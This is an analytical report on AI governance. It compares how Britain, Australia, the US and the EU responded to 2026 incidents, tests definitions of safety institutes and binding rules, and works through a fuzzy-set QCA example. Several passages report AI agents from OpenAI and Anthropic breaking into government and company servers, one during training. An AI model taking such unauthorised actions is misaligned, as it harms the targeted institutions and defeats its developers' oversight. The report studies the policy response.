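| Britain | Extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, 24 October | Spending, not a rule | Institute founded in 2023 |
| Australia | Plan for a regulator and mandatory frontier AI standards, 10 November | None yet | Promise of national AI standards in law, 15 July |
| Australia | Digital Duty of Care Act, 25 November | Binding | Two years of debate about online safety |

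The British money was part of a package that the government published four days before its budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £415 million for AI security: £120 million for the institute, £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defence projects. AFP reported the package in the context of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

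Incidents can explain only part of this package. About 40 per cent of the security money is for biology, which had nothing to do with the break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which probably took some time to negotiate. It is less clear whether the incidents affected the £120 million for the institute. The Treasury may have raised the figure in response to them, or it may have granted a request from the spring. Its correspondence with the institute would show which.

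Britain's proposals for legal duties were more tentative. The Cabinet Office said the government would look at how companies could report near misses as well as serious incidents, and at the risk of AI systems that evade human control. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But ministers chose to add to an existing bill, and had still not decided the details.

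In the United States, technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, days after the Australian disclosure. The incidents may have made the companies and the president more eager to announce something, but they did not change the administration's method, since Trump's order of 2 June had already relied on voluntary cooperation. Members of Congress proposed a duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. In early October the country still had no general requirement to report such behaviour, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

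The European Commission sent information requests to developers without needing a new law, because the AI Act already let it demand information about general-purpose models. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority similarly used existing privacy law to restrict ChatGPT four months after its release. Where authorities already have such powers, an incident can lead to enforcement within weeks, and a researcher who counts only new laws would miss this enforcement.

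Governments now announce AI measures so often that an incident can easily seem to have caused a measure that only happened to follow it. A government that announces an important measure every two months on average, at random times, has about a 63 per cent chance of announcing at least one in the two months after any given date. Three such governments would all do so about a quarter of the time, even if none of them had heard of an incident. A measure that changed after news of an incident is therefore better evidence of the incident's influence than one that was merely announced afterwards.

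### Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act

Australia passed the only new binding law in the table. The Digital Duty of Care Act requires online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and it covers AI chatbots as well as social media, games and apps. A company that breaks it can be fined A$109 million (about US$72 million) or 5 per cent of its global revenue, whichever is higher. Parliament passed the act on 25 November, two months after Albanese revealed the Medicare breach.

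The act grew out of older politics, although the dates suggest a reaction to OpenAI. Australia appointed an eSafety Commissioner in 2015. In November 2024 it banned children under 16 from having social media accounts, after a Senate vote of 34 to 19 (Los Angeles Times, *Australia approves law banning kids under 16 from social media*, 2024). The new act amends the Online Safety Act (Biometric Update, *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*).

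Politicians had argued about a digital duty of care for two years, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*, and the act's provisions reflect those arguments. Users will be able to switch off recommendation algorithms, and the commissioner gains stronger powers to remove fake nude images. The act addresses problems like a chatbot encouraging a teenager to harm herself, but not ones like an agent breaking into a government server during training.

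The politicians quoted in WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law* talked about children, technology companies and free speech. The governing Labor Party lacked a Senate majority and made a deal with the Greens, who got the 5 per cent fines and a right for users to sue. That deal explains the final vote better than the breach does. Anger at OpenAI may have helped the Greens ask for more, but the government already supported the bill, and a draft came out in September.

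The act's passage also shows the limits of foreign pressure. Parliament passed it the day after the American ambassador complained that it would disproportionately burden American companies.

The act does not move Australia into the group with binding AI rules under the definition used for the fifteen jurisdictions, because legislators wrote it for online services in general. A study that counted it as an AI safety law and looked only at the dates would find that the June breach had a strong effect, when it probably had little or none.

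### Australia's plan for frontier AI

The breach had a clearer effect on Australia's other measure, the planned standards for frontier AI, but the government had decided to legislate before it knew about the breach. A Senate committee had recommended an AI law in 2024, with stricter duties for general-purpose models, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. The government dropped its plan for such a law in 2025, then partly reversed itself on 15 July 2026. That day Albanese promised national AI standards in law, with a bill to follow in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*.

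Albanese's reasons in July were mostly economic. He wanted data centres to pay for their own power supply and AI companies to pay Australian artists, and he warned against leaving the country's sovereignty to "foreign monopolies". On the morning of the speech, SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) described a plan for copyright, education, workforce and energy. Anadolu's *'We should not treat AI as a threat'* (2026) noted that the speech contained few specific measures. The speech also covered national security, according to an August analysis in Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia's AI Future*, but reports of it did not describe a safety regulator or a duty to report incidents.

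Safety became much more prominent after the disclosure. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry into AI. Six days later the inquiry's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair wrote to Albanese to recommend independent safety audits and compulsory incident reports. The inquiry covered much more than the breach, including data centres and copyright.

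The government adopted the main ideas on 10 November. Companies that want to offer frontier AI in Australia would have to secure their models during development and use, manage serious risks and quickly report incidents, including behaviour that conflicts with a developer's intentions, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The country's AI Safety Institute would assess models, and a new regulator could penalise companies that refused.

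The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. One was to consider creating a "failure to prevent" crime for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

The reporting duty is the strongest evidence that the incident mattered. Australian politicians complained most about OpenAI's delay, and the government then proposed a rule against such delays. A general wish to regulate AI could have led to many different rules, so the close match between the complaint and the proposed rule is hard to explain without the breach.

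OpenAI and Anthropic made the proposal easier to adopt by telling the inquiry that they would accept mandatory disclosure. Kwon said that society's representatives should make more of these decisions so that companies did not have to. Both companies also had reason to stay on good terms with the government, since each had agreed to be the main customer of a planned Australian data centre that still needed clearance. The economic explanation would therefore predict little resistance to a reporting duty, which costs much less than a delay to a data centre.

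The breach changed what the government intended to put in the bill, but it does not seem to have brought the law forward much, if at all. In July the government planned to introduce a bill in early 2027. By mid-October it hoped to introduce the bill by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, a second-hand report of Australian news coverage. In late November Information Age still described AI safety legislation as something for 2027.

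None of this was law by early December. The review created no new duty and set no starting date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. The inquiry's final report added 46 recommendations, including that outside evaluators have "employee-like access" to AI laboratories. Those recommendations do not change the law either, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Companies may find it harder to support the bill once they see the size of the fines.

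### Public opinion and attention

If alarm drives regulation, a worried public should make action more likely. Australians were worried before they heard about the Medicare breach. In an August survey by JWS Research, 44 per cent saw AI as a risk and only 17 per cent as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The breach may have mattered partly because it connected an existing worry to something familiar, a public health system that Australians value. But public worry had evidently not stopped the government from deciding in 2025 to rely on existing laws and voluntary standards.

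Differences in public opinion between countries do not match the pattern of regulation well. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) used surveys of 48,340 adults in 47 countries from late 2024 and early 2025. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less and considered it less trustworthy. After adjustments for income, education, knowledge of AI and other factors, a country five points higher on a ten-point democracy index scored about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on the survey's scales.

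If public distrust were the main cause of binding rules, the more democratic countries should generally have acted first. But China, one of the least democratic countries in the survey, regulated before any of them, and Switzerland, which is highly democratic, has neither an AI law nor an institute. These comparisons can't rule out an effect of opinion within democracies, and Kiss and Rosa-García did not study regulation at all. They also warn that their results, from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, are correlations and do not prove cause.

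People can be intensely interested in a new technology without being afraid of it. One informal analysis of the years 2015 to 2025 compared worldwide news coverage, Google searches and a hand-made list of regulatory events. After ChatGPT's release, the rate of regulatory events rose from about one every seven months to one a month. News coverage of AI was at its most positive in the same period, which is hard to reconcile with the view that frightening headlines make governments act.

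The author also found that the amount of news coverage did not help predict regulation once search interest was taken into account. This could mean that news matters only when it makes people curious enough to search for more. But the author calls the statistical tests inconclusive, because searches, AI capabilities and regulation may simply have risen together. Another problem is that the list of events counts the adoption of the EU's AI Act in 2024 as regulation after ChatGPT, although the Commission had proposed the act before ChatGPT was released.

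To find out whether attention comes first, researchers would need to date the decision to draft each measure as well as its adoption. They could then check whether searches rose in that country in the weeks before the decision and whether the draft changed afterwards. The Australian standards would show an effect on the draft's contents, but the Digital Duty of Care Act probably would not.

### A shared shock with different responses

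By October 2026 ministers in London, Washington, Brussels and Canberra all knew about the break-ins, but they responded in four different ways. Knowing about the break-ins therefore cannot by itself explain why their responses differed. The shock may not have been the same everywhere. Australia had discovered that an agent had broken into its own government's website, so it had more reason to act than Britain did.

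The United States is the main difficulty for that answer. Hugging Face is an American company, and the break-in there became public two months before the Medicare one. The companies responsible were American too, which should have made it easier for the federal government to impose duties on them. Yet it accepted voluntary promises, while Australia proposed mandatory standards. Australians may have cared more about Medicare than Americans cared about a website for developers. But the two governments also started from different positions, since Albanese had promised AI legislation in July and Trump had chosen a voluntary approach in June.

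Each government mostly used the instrument it already had or preferred. The British government gave more money to an institute that ministers had supported for three years, while the Commission used its existing law. These choices fit the idea that incidents influence when governments act, while other conditions decide what form the action takes. The obvious candidates for those conditions are parties, veto points, existing laws and the interests of domestic companies.

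The Australian case suggests that this division is slightly too neat, because an incident can influence the form of rules as well as their timing, at least when a government is already preparing a bill and has not yet decided what should be in it. The Medicare breach barely changed the legislative timetable, but it led the government to add a regulator, compulsory incident reports and possible criminal penalties to its plan.

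Incidents explain much less about which states have binding rules at all. The EU, France, South Korea, China and Vietnam all had theirs before June 2026, and the governor of Illinois had signed that state's AI law before the July break-in. In the first months after the disclosures, the break-ins led to promises, probably some money and a more ambitious Australian bill, but not to a new binding rule for frontier AI in Britain, Australia or at the US federal level. It is too early to say they never will. Congress took about eight months to pass a law after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, and it had already been working on the bill for four years.

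## What should count as an institute or a binding rule

Australia passed its Digital Duty of Care Act two months after the prime minister revealed the Medicare breach. If the act counts as a binding AI rule, it is the best example supporting the view that incidents prompt states to adopt such rules. Otherwise, the evidence from 2026 consists mainly of plans and promises.

The domestic explanation has the same problem. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report the computing power they used to train very large models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If the order counts as a binding rule, then a Democrat adopted one and a Republican abolished it, as an explanation based on parties predicts, but if only acts of Congress count, there was no such rule under either president, which fits an explanation based on veto points.

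### Three tests for an institute

The simplest way to identify an AI safety institute is by its official name. A researcher can also look at what a body does, or at whether its country belongs to the international network of institutes. All three tests give the same result for Japan but different results in many other cases.

| Body | Official name | Functions | In the network |
|---|---|---|---|
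| Britain's AISI | "Safety" until February 2025 | Tests models, cannot compel companies | Yes |
| The American centre at NIST | "Safety" until June 2025 | Tests models, cannot compel companies | Yes |
| EU AI Office | Never "institute" | Tests models and enforces the AI Act | Yes |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | Never "institute" | Research and testing within a wider remit | Yes |
| China's AI Safety Network | "Safety" but not "institute" | Little sign of government involvement | No |
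| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Passes | Announced, testing unconfirmed | No |
| Kenya (no known body) | None | None | Yes |

The name test is easy to apply but gives the wrong answer when an institute is renamed. Under it, Britain's institute would have stopped counting in February 2025, when the government replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American one four months later, when it too was renamed, although both went on testing models. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* cites 2026 assessments, one of them by the renamed American centre, that put the leading Chinese models about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. Translation is also a problem, because *sécurité*, in the French institute's name, can mean either safety or security.

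Membership of the network is almost as easy to check. In 2026 AISI listed ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. A test based on membership would count Kenya, which has no known institute, and exclude India, which has announced one. Membership would also be a poor outcome measure for a study of foreign influence. Countries join through diplomacy, so the study would find almost by definition that diplomacy matters.

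Some counts are even looser. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) described institutes in nine jurisdictions, including Germany and Italy, as "pledged" at the Seoul summit. Adding Britain and the United States brings the count to eleven. But Japan, one of the nine, already had its institute by then, and neither Germany nor Italy joined the network.

A body's functions are harder to establish but matter most. Araujo and colleagues describe the first institutes as governmental, technical and focused on the safety of advanced AI, without regulatory powers or responsibility for all AI issues. The EU AI Office fits only part of this description. It has a unit for AI safety and evaluates general-purpose models, but it also regulates the whole European AI market.

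CFG argued in 2024 that the AI Office is not an AI safety institute. It was the only body in the comparison with regulatory powers, and it had the broadest remit. The European Commission had designed it to implement the AI Act and only later gave it an institute's duties. More than 104 days after its launch, it still had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist. The regulatory powers are a better reason for doubt than the slow hiring, which is weak evidence because an institute can also start badly.

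Even so, there is a good reason to count the AI Office as an institute. If bodies with regulatory powers were excluded, a state that gave its testing body such powers would no longer count as having an institute, even though it had strengthened that body. Institutes and binding rules would then seem to exclude each other purely because of the definition. The definition used for the fifteen jurisdictions avoids this by counting enforcement powers under binding rules instead.

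Singapore's centre could be counted from either of two dates. It opened in June 2022 with a S$50 million grant, and the government made it the country's AI safety institute in May 2024. A study that used the opening date would make Singapore the first country with an institute, ten months ahead of the British taskforce. The claim that other governments imitated Britain would then look weaker, although nobody in 2022 thought of the centre as an AI safety institute. It is also unclear how similar the centre is to other institutes. CFG reported that Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model, which means attacking it to find weaknesses, but a month later Araujo and colleagues found too little information to tell whether the centre worked like the British and American institutes.

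China's network fails on functions for a different reason. When Araujo and colleagues looked in 2024, the network had a website in English but not in Chinese. They could not tell whether it had contributed to the projects listed on the site or whether its member organisations would have done them anyway. That evidence is two years old, so China's entry may be out of date.

The functional test can also be too strict. By October 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, only Britain had published significant work on concrete evaluations, and Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. If the test had required published results, only Britain's institute would have counted. Such a test would also have misled researchers in late 2026, when the American centre stopped publishing its research, because a body can test models without telling the public.

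### Four tests for a binding rule

Researchers can count a rule as binding when a legislature passes it as a statute written for AI, when it gives companies duties that an authority can enforce, or when companies face penalties for breaking it. They can also count only duties aimed at severe risks from advanced models, such as help with biological weapons. Of four disputed cases, only the EU's AI Act passes all these tests, and it passes one only in part.

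| Measure | AI-specific statute | Enforceable duties | Penalties in force | Severe risks from advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | For some duties | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Yes | Not before 2027 | On paper |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Yes | Barely | None | No |
| China's AI regulations | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly other risks |

Japan's act shows why a statute alone is not enough to count as a binding rule. The act has applied in full since 1 September 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), it requires a national AI plan and creates a headquarters under the prime minister to coordinate policy. The government can ask companies for information, issue guidance and publicise non-compliance. Simpson notes that the government can name companies that use AI to violate human rights. But the act contains no fines or criminal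 penalties for companies.

A recruitment agency might lose clients if the Japanese government announced that its software discriminated against women, but a small developer that sells to foreign customers under another brand might not care about being named. Japan's act therefore gives the government some influence over companies, but no duty it can enforce against one that is willing to accept the publicity. For this reason, Japan is listed among the jurisdictions with only an institute.

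So far, South Korea's act has differed from Japan's more on paper than in practice. A company that failed to label an AI-generated video in December 2026 was breaking the law, but the grace period before penalties had not yet ended. The act still counts as a binding rule because the authorities have the power to enforce it and have chosen to wait. If they keep extending the grace period year after year, it will become hard to defend calling the act binding. The act's safety duties for the most powerful models are weaker evidence of a binding rule, because officials said these duties covered virtually no model at first.

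The EU has one law whose parts apply at different times. Its bans and its duties on general-purpose models already apply, but legislators have postponed most duties on high-risk AI. A postponed duty is still law, and companies may start to prepare for it, but it doesn't protect someone whom hiring software wrongly rejects in 2026. A study of the EU's decision to regulate can use the date the act passed, while a study of whether European companies bear compliance costs needs a separate date for each group of duties.

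China is hard to classify because of the form its rules take. Its internet regulator issues binding measures under broader laws, sometimes jointly with other ministries. Providers of generative AI have duties on training data, security assessments and content, and since September 2025 they have also had to label certain synthetic content. According to *An Evaluation Framework*, China had no standalone AI law by mid-August 2026, although amendments to its Cybersecurity Law had added provisions on AI that January.

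Counting only statutes as binding rules would exclude China, even though its companies have had to obey AI rules for years. It would also remove the main evidence that one-party states regulate AI sooner, leaving only Vietnam. This seems a poor reason to abandon one-party rule as an explanation, because part of what it is meant to explain is why Chinese ministries can make rules without a new statute.

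The test for severe risks comes closest to what most people mean by an AI *safety* rule, but only three of the fifteen jurisdictions pass it: the EU clearly, France because it is an EU member, and South Korea on paper. That leaves one or two independent decisions, too few for any method to separate the four explanations.

### What existing datasets count

The best-known count of AI laws comes from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) searched the legislation of 114 countries for the term "artificial intelligence" and found 204 laws that 39 countries had passed between 2016 and 2024.

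Many of these laws do not regulate AI companies. Among the examples in the 2025 edition, a Belgian decree sets up a committee to advise the government, and a French law allows the media regulator to use AI to detect online piracy, but neither puts a duty on developers. A Latvian law in the same list creates a binding duty to disclose AI-generated content in paid political advertising, but it does not address frontier models.

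The 2026 edition covers only the G20 group of large economies and uses a different method, and its totals differ considerably from the earlier ones. The new count combines automated searches for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" with AI-based analysis of legal texts and manual checks (Our World in Data, *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law*, 2026).

| Country | 2025 edition (laws from 2016 to 2024) | 2026 edition (laws from 2016 to 2025) |
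|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

Stanford HAI's 2026 figures include an extra year, so a country's total should not fall unless the method has changed. Russia's total fell by three-quarters between editions, although the figures show no repeals. Stanford HAI warns that the numbers may differ from earlier ones and that the number of laws does not measure their significance.

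The United States comes first in both editions, although it has no federal law on frontier AI. One of the laws in its 2026 total, the Take It Down Act, requires online platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. It has criminal penalties, but it covers real photographs as well as AI-made ones. China's total is one, probably because its ministries issued most of its binding AI rules as regulations. The chart of national totals has no entry for the EU, which passed the most extensive AI law. Using these totals to measure strictness would make the United States appear 25 times as strict as China.

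*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) avoids this problem by looking at a few texts in detail. It classifies AI regulation by eleven features, including whether a measure is law yet, who enforces it, what sanctions it carries, and whether it covers a technology or particular uses. It aims to compare only binding instruments, and treats the British institute and the EU AI Office as "soft law", its term for arrangements without legal force. That label is misleading for the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act.

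The study compares the EU's AI Act, China's generative AI measures, Biden's executive order, Canada's AI bill and Brazil's. Only the first two were in force when it came out, so the cases are less binding than its purpose suggests. Trump had revoked the order, the Canadian bill had stalled and the Brazilian one was still waiting for a vote in the lower house. The study acknowledges this, and its choice of cases is reasonable for comparing legal designs. But it would be wrong about three jurisdictions if used as a list of adopters. It also couldn't explain why states adopt binding rules, because it leaves out countries that have only voluntary guidelines.

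*An Evaluation Framework*, from August 2026, comes closest to measuring everything a government has done. It treats laws, strategies, guidance, budgets and institutional mandates as a single portfolio, fixed at a stated date. Evaluators score the portfolio on 25 criteria in five categories, from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified). They mark an item "not scorable" when they cannot tell from their search whether a provision exists. This distinction is useful for countries such as Vietnam and Kenya, where "no known institute" could mean that there is none or that one exists but nobody has found it.

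The framework describes the policies of seven countries and the EU but leaves full scoring to later work. Its one example is legal force, on which the EU's and South Korea's AI laws would each receive a 5 and Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance would receive a 2.

That three-point gap between Singapore and the EU would nearly disappear in the overall score. Each of the five categories has a weight of 20 per cent. Enforceability is one of six equally weighted criteria in its category, and legal force is one of at least four items within enforceability. Legal force therefore makes up at most 0.2 × 1/6 × 1/4, or about 0.8 per cent, of the total, so the gap alone would move the overall score by no more than 0.025 points. Even a three-point gap on enforceability as a whole would move it by only 0.1 points. The framework advises readers to start with the separate categories, and anyone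 studying binding rules would have to do so.

### Eight borderline cases under two definitions

To see how much definitions matter, suppose two researchers classify the same eight jurisdictions in early December 2026. One uses loose definitions, counting any national body for AI safety as an institute, even one that the government has only announced or has weak links to. This researcher also counts any law or regulation written for AI as a binding rule if it addresses how companies behave, with or without penalties.

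The other researcher defines both terms strictly. An institute must be a working government body that mainly evaluates advanced AI and has no regulatory powers. A binding rule must be written for AI and carry penalties that companies already face.

| Jurisdiction | Loose definition | Strict definition | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Both | Rules only | AI Office has regulatory powers |
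| China | Both | Rules only | Safety network has weak government links |
| South Korea | Both | Institute only | Penalties have not started |
| Japan | Both | Institute only | AI law has no penalties |
| Singapore | Institute only | Neither | University centre with a wider remit |
| Australia | Institute only | Neither | Institute not yet working in March 2026 |
| India | Institute only | Neither | Guidelines still proposed an institute in November 2025 |
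| United States | Institute only | Institute only | No difference |

Seven of the eight jurisdictions change group depending on whether the loose or the strict definition is used. Australia is the least certain, because the AI Policy Observatory last updated its entry in March. If the Australian institute has started work since then, only six change. The classification of the fifteen jurisdictions falls between the two definitions. It differs from the loose one on Japan and China, and from the strict one on the EU, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and India.

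The claim that international summits lead governments to create institutes fits the evidence only under the loose definition of an institute. All eight jurisdictions took part in the Bletchley summit of 2023, and all eight have an institute under that definition. Under the strict definition, only South Korea, Japan and the United States do. A minister can announce an institute quickly, but hiring researchers and getting access to models takes money and years of political support. Summits could therefore explain why governments announce institutes much better than they explain why some governments build working ones.

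The definition can also determine whether there is a difference between countries to explain, as Japan and South Korea show. If a binding rule must be enforceable but its penalties need not have started, South Korea has one and Japan does not. The economic explanation struggles to account for this difference because the two countries have similar economic interests. The difference disappears under the loose definition, by which both countries have rules, and under the strict one, by which neither does.

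Four of the eight jurisdictions have both an institute and rules under the loose definition, but none do under the strict one. This drop is weak evidence that governments treat institutes and rules as alternatives, because part of it comes from the strict definition not counting regulators as institutes.

### A yes-or-no outcome or a graded one

The case for a yes-or-no outcome is strongest for laws. Brazil's bill has passed one chamber, but no company has to obey it unless it becomes law. A graded scale might give Brazil a 0.5, which would treat a bill that may never pass as if it were a weak law. To test claims about necessary and sufficient conditions, researchers also need states that clearly did or didn't adopt a rule. And other researchers can check a yes or no more easily than a choice between a 3 and a 4 on a graded scale.

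A yes-or-no outcome hides large differences between countries, though. Japan and Switzerland both count as having no binding rule, but Japan's government can publicly name companies under its AI law, while Switzerland's has only promised a draft. Britain and the United States both have institutes, but the British one has about eight times the budget. This is an especially serious problem for testing the economic explanation, which predicts that companies will weaken rules as well as block them. South Korean companies got legislators to drop a list of banned practices, and a study that records only whether the act passed would miss that.

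Grades can look more exact than they are. On the framework's scale, the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, so averages can mislead. Evaluators may also disagree about whether a provision is "partial" or "clear". The framework recommends that two people score the same portfolio separately and, before discussing their scores, measure their agreement using a statistic that can weight large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Until someone does this for complete portfolios, small differences between countries' grades mean little.

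The four tests for a binding rule do not fall into a single order from weakest to strongest. Japan has a statute but no penalties, while China imposes penalties without a statute. A researcher who gives each country a single grade therefore has to decide which matters more, and that depends on the explanation being tested. The statute matters more when studying how parties and veto points affect legislatures, while penalties matter more when studying what companies were unable to prevent.

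Keeping the tests separate is probably the best compromise. Researchers can record a yes or no for each test and the date the answer changed, and choose the test that fits their question before they look at the results. South Korea's act would have one date for its passage in December 2024, another for its entry into force in January 2026, and no date for a first fine.

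## How scoring the conditions changes the result

Researchers have to define the conditions as carefully as the outcome. A "strong AI industry" could mean one frontier developer, a thousand start-ups or a high level of private investment, and a country may meet one of these definitions but not the others. When a study has only a few cases, the choice of definition can determine whether a finding appears at all.

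Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) makes these decisions visible because researchers must score every case on every condition. The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced the method in 1987. It suits comparisons with too many cases to study each in depth and too few for ordinary statistics. Researchers use it to find combinations of conditions that are necessary or sufficient for an outcome, and more than one combination can lead to the same outcome. In the original version, a state is either in a set, such as "rich countries", or outside it. Fuzzy-set QCA allows partial membership between 0 and 1, so a state can have a score of 0.7 in that set.

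*Destined for Balance?* (Sun and Chen, 2025) uses fuzzy-set QCA to explain how eight states govern AI: the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia. It includes each state's scores, so readers can repeat the analysis with a calculator and see how changing a score affects the result.

### What Sun and Chen measured

The study's outcome is decentralised governance, meaning that power over AI is spread among local governments, companies, universities and civil society rather than held by a central authority. The measure combines the number of national AI strategies and laws, the number of local ones, a published rating of how active non-state groups are, and counts of open AI models, open datasets and developer communities.

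Three conditions were expected to matter: income, research capacity and ethical risk. Income is measured as gross national income per person. Research capacity combines articles, patents, AI systems, supercomputers and private investment. Ethical risk combines the AI incidents that governments reported between 2017 and 2023 with gaps in internet use between men and women and between richer and poorer people.

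The study does not measure whether a state has an AI safety institute or a binding rule. The United States and China are its two most decentralised states, yet at the national level the United States has an institute but no binding rules, while China has binding rules but no recognised institute. France and Germany have different scores but are subject to the same EU law. The study therefore cannot be used to explain why states adopt either measure. It is useful because its conditions resemble some of those in the economic and incident explanations, and because a study of adoption would face the same scoring problems. It has no condition for foreign influence or for the party in power.

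### Calibration

*Calibration* turns raw data into set-membership scores. For the outcome, Sun and Chen first combined the indicators into one number per state, from 0.048 for Russia to 0.768 for China. They then set three anchors. A state at 0.671 or above counts as fully decentralised, and one below 0.067 counts as fully outside the set. A state at 0.137, the *crossover point*, is neither in nor out of the set.

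The standard formula places the other states on an S-shaped curve. For a value above the crossover:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 3 × (value − crossover) ÷ (upper anchor − crossover)

The American value of 0.490 gives z = 3 × 0.353 ÷ 0.534 = 1.99, and a score of 0.88. Below the crossover, the formula uses the distance to the lower anchor instead. These are the resulting scores, with income rounded to two decimals:

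| State | High income | Strong research | High ethical risk | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| China | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Germany | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| France | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Singapore | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| India | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Brazil | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Russia | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

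The crossover point matters most, since it determines which states count as examples of a set. Rutten (2025), in *A Handout for Getting Calibration Right*, argues that it has to mark a real difference between cases. In his example, a household is poor if it cannot make ends meet. The minimum wage is a defensible crossover point for poverty because someone who knew about living costs set it for a related purpose. The middle of the income distribution is not a defensible choice, because households just above it live much like those just below.

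Sun and Chen's anchors for the outcome, research capacity and ethical risk appear to break this rule. Sun and Chen give theoretical reasons for how they score research and risk, but all nine anchors match the 95th, 50th and 5th percentiles of their eight states. The crossover for decentralisation, 0.137, is the midpoint between Brazil (0.119) and France (0.154). Because this crossover is the median, half the states had to count as decentralised, however centralised the group was as a whole.

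The cutoff also depends on which countries are in the sample. If Singapore were removed, the median would equal France's own value, and France would score exactly 0.5, neither in nor out, even though its policy had not changed.

Sun and Chen did use an outside standard for income, the World Bank's income groups, but they scored upper-middle-income countries as "more in than out" of the high-income set. That set therefore includes China and Brazil, although both fall below the World Bank's high-income line of about $14,000 per person. If Sun and Chen had used that line as the crossover, only the United States, Germany and Singapore would have had both high income and strong research.

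### The truth table

The next step is a *truth table*, which has a row for every possible combination of present and absent conditions. Three conditions give 2³ = 8 rows. Where a row requires a condition to be absent, a state's score on that condition becomes 1 minus the original. The state's membership in the row is the lowest of its scores on the row's conditions. Each state belongs to the row where its membership is above 0.5.

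Germany scores 1.00 on income, 0.54 on research and 0.29 on risk. Its membership in the row "high income, strong research, low risk" is the lowest of 1.00, 0.54 and 0.71 (1 minus its risk score). That is 0.54, which is above 0.5, so Germany is assigned to that row. Singapore is in the same row, with a membership of 0.52. The United States and China are in the row for high income, strong research and high risk, and France and Russia are in the row for high income, weak research and low risk. Brazil and India are each the only country in their row, and the other three rows are empty.

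Simplifying the truth table discards much of the detail in fuzzy scores. *Making degreeness count in QCA* (Rutten 2025) points out that this step uses only which side of the threshold a case is on. China's score of 0.53 for ethical risk therefore puts it in the same row as the United States, which scores 0.96.

### Consistency and coverage

The researcher then has to decide which rows are sufficient for the outcome. *Consistency* measures how reliably a condition or combination goes with the outcome. Ragin (2024), in *QCA Research Notes*, calls consistency scores fundamental to the method. *Coverage* measures how much of the outcome a combination accounts for. If X is a state's membership in the combination and Y its membership in the outcome, the formulas for sufficiency are:

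consistency = Σ min(X, Y) ÷ Σ X

coverage = Σ min(X, Y) ÷ Σ Y

Σ is the sum over all states, and min(X, Y) is the smaller of the two scores. Consistency is perfect when no state's X is larger than its Y. A state such as Singapore, which belongs strongly to the combination but weakly to the outcome, lowers consistency.

Sun and Chen's main finding is that high income and strong research capacity together are sufficient for decentralised governance. In the table below, X is the lower of a state's income and research scores, and Y is its decentralisation score. The last column shows the results if China's Y were 0.20.

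| State | X | Y | Smaller of X and Y | Smaller if China's Y is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| China | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Germany | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| France | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Singapore | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| India | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Brazil | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Russia | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
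| Total | 3.38 | 3.76 | 2.91 | 2.31 |

Consistency is 2.91 ÷ 3.38 = 0.861 and coverage is 2.91 ÷ 3.76 = 0.774, as Sun and Chen report. Research capacity alone gives the same result, because every state scores at least as high on income as on research, so the lower of the two scores is always the research score.

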